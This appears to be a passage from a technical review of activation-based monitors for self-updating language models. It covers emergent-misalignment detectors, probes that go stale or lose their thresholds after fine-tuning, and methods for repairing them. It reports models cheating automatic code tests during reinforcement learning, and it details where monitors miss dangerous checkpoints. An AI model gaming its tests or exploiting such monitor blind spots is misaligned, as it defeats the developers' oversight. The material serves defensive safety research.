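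A developer still has to know how much change is dangerous. For each model, the researchers fitted a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. They measured the actual rate by asking each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, the threshold is five misaligned answers, so a single answer can change the label of a borderline checkpoint.

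Reading the activations takes little compute, since it needs only 115 prompts with no text generation, seven projections and one prediction. The behavioural test needs 72 written answers, each graded twice. Most of the work is in fitting the random forests, because the researchers had to run the behavioural test on all 624 calibration checkpoints, which took about 45,000 answers and 90,000 gradings. That work is worthwhile only if a developer can reuse the monitor over many similar training runs.

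### How well the monitor worked

The calibration runs used four data sets: insecure code, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests that the model obeys, bad medical advice, and school mathematics. Nghiem and colleagues then tested the monitor on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. They used LoRA to fine-tune each of the four models three times on each of these three data sets. This gave 36 test runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

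The table compares their monitor with some simpler ones on the same checkpoints:

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main direction of movement only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

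The seven-trait monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms, and all 5 false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous. A monitor using seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

The monitor gave little advance warning, however. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The monitor is better understood as a low-compute substitute for running the behavioural test at every checkpoint.

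The low error rates also depend on what the calibration data contained. When the researchers left the bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The two harmful data sets in the main test also consist largely of bad advice, so calibrating on the medical data probably helped the monitor with them. In a later experiment, the researchers removed all the advice data from calibration, and the monitor missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they added stories that encourage reckless sports to the calibration data, it missed 7.6%. So the calibration data need not cover the same subject as the later training, but they must include enough runs in which the model goes wrong. A developer whose earlier runs were all harmless could not fit the monitor.

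A fall along the honesty direction helps predict misaligned answers, but it doesn't establish that the model has become less honest in particular. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions on the test checkpoints as the full monitor, and one that used honesty alone missed just 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. The traits that mattered most varied from model to model.

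### Why distance alone is not enough

An alarm based only on how far the activations have moved would go off for both harmful and beneficial changes. In the two-dimensional example, the activation moved a distance of 2.24. If it had ended at (3, 7), it would have moved just as far, but its harmlessness score would have risen by 2.2 and its power-seeking score would have fallen by 0.4.

Nghiem and colleagues found that one direction accounts for 78.6% of the variation among the calibration runs at the end of training. A model that moves along it mostly becomes less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Almost all the data sets, even school mathematics, moved LLaMA and Gemma this way. The dangerous runs generally moved further, so the distance is informative. But two LLaMA runs moved equally far, and the one trained on insecure code ended with 4.0% misaligned answers, while the one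 trained on subtle misinformation ended with 29.2%. The two runs changed differently on the seven separate traits, which the distance alone doesn't show.

The *benign control* tests this more directly. For each run, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, paired either with answers that endorse recklessness or with safety-conscious answers that GPT-4o wrote. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4% at the end of training, depending on the model, while the rate stayed below 0.5% with the careful answers. On LLaMA, the careful answers still moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, and all the checkpoints it missed had misalignment rates only slightly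 above the 6% threshold.

In this control, a separate distance limit for each model would have distinguished the finished harmful runs from the finished harmless ones. No single limit would work for both models, because the harmless LLaMA runs moved further than the harmful Qwen runs, even after the adjustment for the length of the activations. When the researchers extended harmless fine-tuning to 626 steps, an alarm based only on movement along the main direction wrongly flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They largely solved this by fitting a new alarm that also accounts for the number of training steps.

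### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used directions of this kind to monitor fine-tuning. A persona vector represents a character trait and is computed by the same sort of subtraction. To compare the approaches, Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the "evil" vector in each of their four models. They had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses, kept the coherent pairs that showed the intended contrast, and subtracted the average activation of the helpful responses from that of the evil ones. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the model had moved along this vector.

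The persona vector caught almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits, but it also raised an alarm on a quarter of the safe ones. A random forest cut the false alarms to 8.4% but missed 14.7% of the dangerous checkpoints. This supports combining several traits, although it isn't a full test of persona vectors, because Nghiem and colleagues used only one and had to choose the layer themselves for two of the models. The number of directions may not explain the whole difference, since the honesty direction missed few dangerous checkpoints on its own. It could also matter that the persona vector comes from activations during the response, while the trait directions come from the end of the prompt.

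### When the monitor needs recalibration

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the same monitors to models whose weights they had fine-tuned in full, the AUROC stayed at about 0.93, but the monitors missed 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. The predictions still ranked the checkpoints well but were too low for the old threshold. Rewording the instructions used to produce the trait directions also raised the miss rate, from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUROC barely changed.

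A monitor can perform much worse on a new model. One fitted to the four smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, but missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 14B. Refitting it on Qwen 14B's calibration runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

The monitoring failure that matters most for a self-updating model occurred when training started from an already misaligned version. The monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibrating it didn't reliably balance misses against false alarms. The subtraction may be part of the reason, since it counts the starting model as having moved by zero even when that model is misaligned. If a model becomes misaligned during its third update, and the developer measures the fourth only from the end of the third, the reading could look normal even though the model is still dangerous. Measuring from the original, tested version would at least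 include the earlier movement, but the developer would still need to check that the old trait directions work on the changed model.

Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, deliberately hidden backdoors, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, or models that choose their own training data. The self-updating system closest to their setup is SEAL, which also fine-tunes with LoRA, but a monitor for SEAL would need its own calibration.

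### Reading reward hacking from activations

Wilhelm and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each, they trained one LoRA correction on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations of both versions through a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses each activation as thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. They then fitted classifiers that use these features to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' scores over the tokens and the last four layers.

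The researchers tested the monitor on versions that had not been used to fit it, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. They compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. These are good results for new versions, but the classifiers learned to identify which data set a version was trained on, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so they may respond partly to other differences between the two data sets, such as style.

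Wilhelm and colleagues monitored LoRA corrections after training had finished, not at successive checkpoints. Their main text describes fine-tuning on a data set, but an appendix names GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so it is unclear how far their results apply to reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used GRPO to train open models on programming problems, with automatic tests that the model could cheat. It could, for example, return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. In the main experiment, on a model with 14 billion weights, the share of cheating solutions eventually reached about 65%. The researchers looked for three abilities that might come before cheating: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and spotting how to exploit the difference. They measured each in three ways: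 other language models graded the reasoning the model wrote during training, the researchers asked the model directly about fixed solutions, and they projected its activations just before it answered those questions. The written reasoning revealed less than the direct questions did. The table gives the approximate training step at which each ability appeared in the activations and in the answers to the direct questions:

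| Ability | In the activations | In the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Spotting an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25% of solutions in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The signal for spotting exploits appeared in the activations 68 steps earlier. The earlier signals are weaker grounds for an alarm, because a model that can judge its own code is also more useful for honest work.

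Beigi and colleagues computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after cheating had become common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints, so a developer at step 96 would not have had them yet. Directions from a previous run might work for the next one, but the developer would have to check that they do. The signal also appeared in the activations only four to seven steps before it appeared in the model's answers, so a developer could have got most of the early warning by asking the model.

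The directions seem to be connected to the cheating. When the researchers removed all three from the activations, the share of cheating solutions fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. But the number of ordinary failures rose.

In a further experiment, Beigi and colleagues replaced the faulty tests around step 180 with tests that the model could not cheat. Cheating fell from 40% of solutions to 3%. But when they asked the model about a fixed set of cheating solutions, its answers still showed all three abilities in about 73% of cases, almost the same as before. They tracked the abilities only through these answers, not through the model's activations. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who checked only how often the model cheated would have concluded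 just before the faulty tests returned that the problem was almost gone.

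## Why a fixed probe fails on a changed model, and how it is repaired

A *stale probe* is one that a developer fitted to an earlier version of a model and that no longer reads the current version reliably. The probe and its threshold stay the same while the update changes the activations, and this can make the probe unreliable in three ways:

- *Erasure*: the updated model no longer represents the property at the layer the probe reads, so a new probe would fail there too.
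- *Rotation*: the model still represents the property, but along a different direction in activation space.
- *Score shift*: the old direction still separates harmful cases from harmless ones, but the scores have moved or spread out together, so the threshold is in the wrong place.

One update can cause more than one of these. A developer who has labelled prompts can usually tell them apart by testing the old probe on the updated model and then fitting a new probe for comparison:

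| | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | falls | low |
| Rotation | falls | high |
| Score shift | unchanged | high |

### What a rotation costs

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives how much accuracy a rotation should cost under simple assumptions. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow two normal curves with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between their averages, measured in units of that spread. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, which gives

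AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If the activations also form two round clouds and the update turns the line between their centres by an angle θ, the old probe picks up only cos θ of the separation. The table works this out for a probe that starts with d′ = 2. The last column assumes that the developer keeps the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Rotation | Separation left | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
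|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 27% |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

A rotation of 30° lowers the AUROC by only 0.03, but the probe catches about a quarter fewer harmful prompts. Small changes in AUROC can therefore matter a lot for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

### How often fine-tuning damages a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan fitted linear probes to two open models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and tested them unchanged on updated versions of those models. The probes looked for four properties of a prompt: harmful content, high stakes, personal information, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is, which Duan calls refusal-compliance.

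Some of the updates only *quantised* the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a correction to the weights, and either kept the correction separate or merged it into them. QLoRA trains a LoRA correction on a quantised model. Each test cell is one combination of model, property, update, layer and probe-training sample. Duan counts an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large, and treats a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

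| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

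The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is clear, but the 2,520 cells are weaker evidence than that many independent results would be, because they come from only 21 updated models. Duan read each model at six layers, for four properties, with five versions of every probe. Only eight of the 21 are distinct fine-tuned models, since the merged versions repeat the separate ones. Duan trained one of the LoRA corrections three times with different random seeds, and the median loss varied by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the result.

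Merged and separate LoRA gave nearly identical results, which shows that the change to the weights degrades the probe's performance, whichever way the developer applies it. QLoRA did the most harm around the middle layers.

The damage depended heavily on the property being probed, with large drops in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful content, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal-compliance. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces personal information more easily because it is a narrow detail of the text, whereas harm is a broad theme. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, which may have altered what that probe reads. But training on a property doesn't always damage its probe, because the refusal-compliance probe stayed fairly accurate after other fine-tuning retrained the models' refusals. The high-stakes figure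 is the least informative of the four because Duan wrote those prompts from templates.

As in the rotation example, detection at a low false-positive rate worsened more than ranking did. The median AUROC of the harmful-content probes fell by 0.024, while the share of harmful prompts they detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Most of the old probes' lost AUROC seems to come from rotation. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. The activations still contained the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probes used.

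However, all four properties belong to the prompt, which doesn't change when the model does. Auditors of a self-updating model will often care more about properties of its behaviour, such as whether an answer is deceptive. In a comparison of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. This is too little data to be conclusive, but it suggests that the main results may overstate how well monitors of behaviour work after the model changes.

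A developer with many probes could check the most vulnerable ones first. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before the update is tested, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. Rechecking the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops than simpler ways of choosing what to recheck. On a model it had not been trained on, the predictor did little better than simple averages, so a developer would need records of past updates to the same model.

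### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Score shift is harder to notice because it can leave the ranking intact, as it largely did for Nghiem and colleagues' monitor after full fine-tuning.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a standard normal curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the scores of harmful prompts have the same spread and an average of 2, the probe catches 37% of harmful prompts. Now suppose an update adds 1.29 to every score. The threshold is then only 2.33 − 1.29 = 1.04 standard deviations above the harmless average, so the probe flags 15% of harmless prompts.

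| Change to all scores | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Increase of 1.29 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Decrease of 1.29 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |

The AUROC stays the same because harmful and harmless scores have all shifted by the same amount. Operators would probably notice an increase in scores quickly, since users would complain about blocked requests. A decrease is more dangerous because the monitor would hardly ever fire, much as it would if there were nothing harmful to detect.

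A change in the spread of the scores has a similar effect. If an update multiplied every one by 1.5, the old threshold would flag 6% of harmless prompts instead of 1%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a case very close to the example. They fitted probes for harmful requests to published open models with up to 9 billion weights, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to a later release. When they moved from the base version of Mistral 7B to the *instruct* version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, which was the largest AUROC change in their 18 main tests.

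The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of those tests and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria, which depend on AUROC, would not have called any of the 18 probes stale. The table gives some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
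| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The multiple for the first row is higher than 15.12 / 1.01 because Shire and Kim split the prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the ratios. The last row uses different prompts from the others, so its detection rates aren't comparable with theirs. The probe in that row is the only one that became too permissive, and it missed about half of the harmful prompts it had previously caught.

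These results show that a threshold can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it will. Shire and Kim chose nine of the tests without a fixed rule, and the threshold failed in eight of them, compared with three of the nine they chose by a rule set in advance. The two groups also differ in the kind of update and the prompt format. The way the probe reads the tokens can also reverse the result. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct replaced Llama 3 8B Instruct, a probe that averaged over the user's message raised more than twice as many false alarms as before, while a probe that read only the last token, at a newly selected layer, raised less than half as many as before.

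Their controlled experiment is closer to a developer's own updates. They used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Mistral 7B on either general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that teaches safer answers. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 training steps on general instructions and 21 times its target after 25 steps on the safety data. After 100 steps on the safety data it was lower, at about 10 times the target, so fewer steps don't always mean a smaller effect. Shire and Kim think safety training may move harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, but they trained each version only once and don't claim to have shown the cause.

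The median AUROC loss after LoRA also differed between the two studies, at 0.037 for Duan and only about 0.009 for Shire and Kim, who cannot explain the difference. The studies used different models, training data and properties. The choice of tokens may also contribute, since Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens.

### Detecting a shifted threshold without new labels

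The most direct check is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count should be about ten, and chance alone will move it by about three. Shire and Kim therefore also tried an estimate that uses the average and spread of all 1,000 scores:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

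Here T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. For the increase of 1.29 in the example, the ratio is 0.149 / 0.0099, or about 15. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

They compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. A combination counts as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate prompts had at least doubled or halved:

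| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of harmless prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. A test for any change in the scores catches slightly more of the damage, but it flags almost half of the undamaged cases. Comparing the activations is no better. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard measure of similarity was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled.

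The change in the average alone isn't enough to explain these failures. Shire and Kim made predictions in advance for 63 cases, and in 22 of them the false-positive rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5. A calculation using the change in both average and spread came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 17 of those 22 cases, while one using the average alone did so in nine.

### Probes on successor models

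Some large updates leave a probe's ranking almost unchanged. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to the developer's instruct version of each model and to a *distilled* version. DeepSeek had made the distilled versions by fine-tuning the base models on about 800,000 examples written with the help of its stronger model, R1. The probes had to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

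Distillation rotated the direction between harmless and harmful prompts by 30° to 35°, and instruction training rotated it by 17° to 34°. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.011 on the distilled models, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 on the instruct models. On prompts that Tsatsos had not used to fit the probes, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The simple calculation predicted that the old probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. The likely reason is that a probe responds only to movement along its own direction w, and real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so part of the rotation can go into directions the probe ignores. Directions for unrelated features, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so an angle of 30° isn't a sign that training has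 changed how the model represents harm in particular. A developer should measure the old probe's accuracy instead of inferring it from the angle.

This contradicts Duan's findings less than it may seem to, because Tsatsos used XSTest, the same prompt collection that Duan used for the refusal-compliance probe, and fine-tuning damaged that probe the least of Duan's probes. A probe for personal information might do much worse on the same distilled models.

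The thresholds were again less reliable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. The probes were probably responding in part to the wording of the prompts. Their AUROC on this set was 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the text. A probe that mostly detects keywords may transfer well to a new model, but this gives little assurance that a probe for the model's own intentions would too.

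### Following probes through post-training

Researchers can see when a probe's direction changes by using OLMo, a family of open models with published checkpoints from several stages of training. After pre-training, OLMo's developers apply supervised fine-tuning, then preference training (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, across the training stages of OLMo 3. The cosine between the base version's probe direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.83 for the one with 32 billion, or rotations of about 44° and 34°. The cosine among the later stages was at least 0.998, a rotation of less than 4°, so nearly all of the rotation happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

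Shire and Kim found the same pattern in the thresholds for OLMo 2. The false-positive rate rose almost sixfold between the base model and the supervised stage, although the prompt format changed at the same time. It then rose by only about 5% at each of the next two stages. They also describe two anonymous studies of OLMo 3 with similar results. *Fighting the drift* attributes most of the loss in probe accuracy to the supervised stage. *The base case* reports that rankings persist while thresholds drift, and that updates to an already post-trained model move the threshold less than updates to a base model.

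This is encouraging for a model that starts updating itself after post-training, but Duan's fine-tuning also started from post-trained models and caused large drops in more than 40% of the cells. The content of the training probably matters more than its timing.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the properties these studies probed for. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base version, whatever the number of labelled examples. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), new probes for information that OLMo 2 7B has to track within a prompt rose in accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage, then levelled off. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues suggest in *Feature Drift* that the base model's features remain relevant after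 fine-tuning but their distribution changes, which may explain why old probes can still go wrong.

A model can also represent something without acting on it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's success rate in recalling the right item from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of the probes showed no clear trend. According to the paper, the probe results don't prove that the information stayed constant. Still, a developer who looked only at the probes would have missed the decline in recall.

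A probe's design can determine how long it stays accurate during pre-training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that predict a model's benchmark performance. The AUROC of a probe trained with its own LoRA correction to the model's weights fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, because the correction no longer suited the changed weights. Another design kept an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on the later checkpoints of Apertus, an open model with 8 billion weights.

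### Resetting the threshold

The repairs differ in what a developer must have stored and in which failure they address:

| Repair | What it needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | The false-positive rate |
| Realigning the activations | The same unlabelled prompts, run through both versions | Usually the ranking |
| Refitting the probe | Labelled harmful and harmless cases | The ranking, if the model still represents the property |
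| Anchor-relative coordinates | A probe built this way before the update, and a fixed set of examples | Often the ranking |

None of them is more trustworthy than the stored prompts it relies on and the source of the update.

To reset a threshold, the developer scores 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and sets the new threshold so that ten of the prompts reach it. In the example where every score rose by 1.29, the new threshold would be 3.62, and the probe would again flag 1% of harmless prompts and catch 37% of harmful ones. In nine of Shire and Kim's tests, resetting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

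Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection if the separation has also shrunk. On Mistral 7B, the probe caught 71% of harmful prompts in one of the two collections before the update, and 63% afterward with the reset threshold. In the example with a 60° rotation, resetting the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would still leave detection at 9%.

The stored prompts must also resemble the ones the monitor will see. In *The base case*, Shire and Kim found that using harmless prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. A developer could instead use live traffic and choose the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of all requests as before, but this works only if the share of harmful requests stays the same. If misuse increases, the threshold rises and the monitor becomes less sensitive. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from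 1% to 5%, the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, compared with 37% to 71% before the update.

A related repair failed more badly when it used ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim's probes first *standardise* each activation by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed on a set of prompts that was half harmful. Recomputing both on a similarly balanced set after the update left the false-positive rate at 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. Recomputing them on traffic that was 99% harmless raised the rate to between 5 and 24 times the target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine tests. The average of a balanced set lies halfway between harmful and harmless prompts, but the average of ordinary traffic lies among the harmless ones, so subtracting it makes a typical harmless prompt appear halfway towards harmful.

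### Realigning the activations

Realignment addresses rotation. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, without needing to know which prompts are harmful, and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible. The old probe then reads the mapped activation:

score = w · (A x) + b

For example, suppose an update rotates every activation in a two-dimensional model by 90°, so that (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives the original activation a score of 3 and the rotated one a score of −4. Multiplying the rotated activation by the matrix that reverses the rotation restores the score of 3.

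Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. A cell counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have passed at 0.71. The actual results were much better than this low bar. The personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to their original AUROC of about 0.86. The method failed when Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts from the two versions, which confirms that it depends on real correspondences between them.

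In *Fighting the drift*, Shire and Kim report less consistent results from the post-training of OLMo 3 and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap, but the realigned probe sometimes did worse than a new probe, and sometimes worse than the unrepaired one.

Shire and Kim's own tests show that a realigned probe also needs a new threshold. They fitted A with ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large entries, and with the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections. Both preserved the AUROC, which had barely fallen before realignment. But the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with Procrustes. An activation in these models has about 4,000 numbers, so 1,000 prompts can't determine a general map exactly, and small errors in the scores matter most near a strict threshold.

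### Refitting with labels

A developer can correct for both rotation and score shift by fitting a new probe to the updated model and setting a new threshold. Fitting a new probe also tests for erasure. If no new probe can find a property, the property is either gone from that layer or no longer readable by that kind of probe.

How much work it takes to repair a probe depends on what the labels describe. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model receives it, so a developer can label such prompts once and reuse them after every update. A label such as "the model lied in this answer" applies only to the answer that one version gave. The updated model may answer differently, so someone has to collect and judge new answers. For a model that updates every hour, this would be impractical unless another model did the judging, and training on its labels would then build its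 mistakes into the probe.

### Describing activations by their distance to anchors

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, a developer can build one that depends less on the model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, called *anchors*. They describe each new activation by its angle to the activation of every anchor:

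r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

A linear probe then takes these angles as input instead of the activation. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new version once to get their new activations, and leaves the probe unchanged.

Suppose the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and x is (3, 4). The angles between x and the anchors are 53° and 37°. If an update rotates all three vectors by 90°, x becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles stay the same. If the update instead adds 5 to the first coordinate of each original vector, the angles change to 27° and 15°. The method compensates fully for a pure rotation, but a shift in the activations can still change the scores.

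The preferred version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so the developer doesn't have to choose a layer. Bakker and Louizos tested it on two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, after fine-tuning them on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA. These probes kept more of their accuracy than ordinary probes or single-layer anchored probes did. Shire and Kim report that the ordinary probes had lost an average of 5 to 10 percentage points of AUROC under LoRA. Duan's refusal-compliance probes, which used the same prompt collection, had a median loss of only half a point, although that figure also includes quantised models.

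Without an update, the anchored probes were slightly worse than ordinary probes at detecting unsafe answers, with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two sets of prompts, compared with 0.965 and 0.886. They were better at predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.818 compared with 0.779.

The clearest failures came when Bakker and Louizos moved probes between separately trained models, which is a harder test than an update. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while anchored ones worked well. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, an anchored probe for correct maths solutions scored only 0.52, although a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. Anchored probes for true answers also fell to near chance on Llama 3.2 3B. In both cases the model still represented the property, but the transferred probe could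 not detect it. A developer would need labelled cases from the new model to notice this failure directly.

### Repairing a probe after many updates

Duan and Shire and Kim tested repairs after one update at a time, while a self-updating model may accept hundreds. Resetting the threshold should still work after many updates, since each reset uses only the current scores. Realignment needs more care, because errors could build up if a developer maps each version to the one before it and chains the maps. If every map kept 98% of the separation and the losses multiplied, a chain of 20 would keep 67%.

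Mapping each new version directly to the original avoids this build-up. It requires storing the original activations for the reference prompts, but 1,000 prompts with 4,096 numbers each take up only about 8 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The direct map may still become less accurate as the model moves further from the original, so the developer would need to test the repaired probe periodically on labelled cases and refit it when it ranks them less accurately.

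## Telling harmful drift from ordinary change

A repaired probe can show that an update has changed a model, but every useful update changes the model. Learning a new programming language, for example, must change a model's activations and answers. *Harmful drift* is a change relative to the reference model that makes the updated model more likely, in any setting where people will use it, to do something its developer considers unacceptable. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as unacceptable before testing, and then show that the increase over the reference model is too large to be chance.

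### Three kinds of drift

Drift can occur in a model's activations, its behaviour or its dispositions. Behaviour is what the model does in a particular test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. A developer can't observe a disposition directly and has to infer it from behaviour under several conditions.

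The three often move together, but each pair can come apart:

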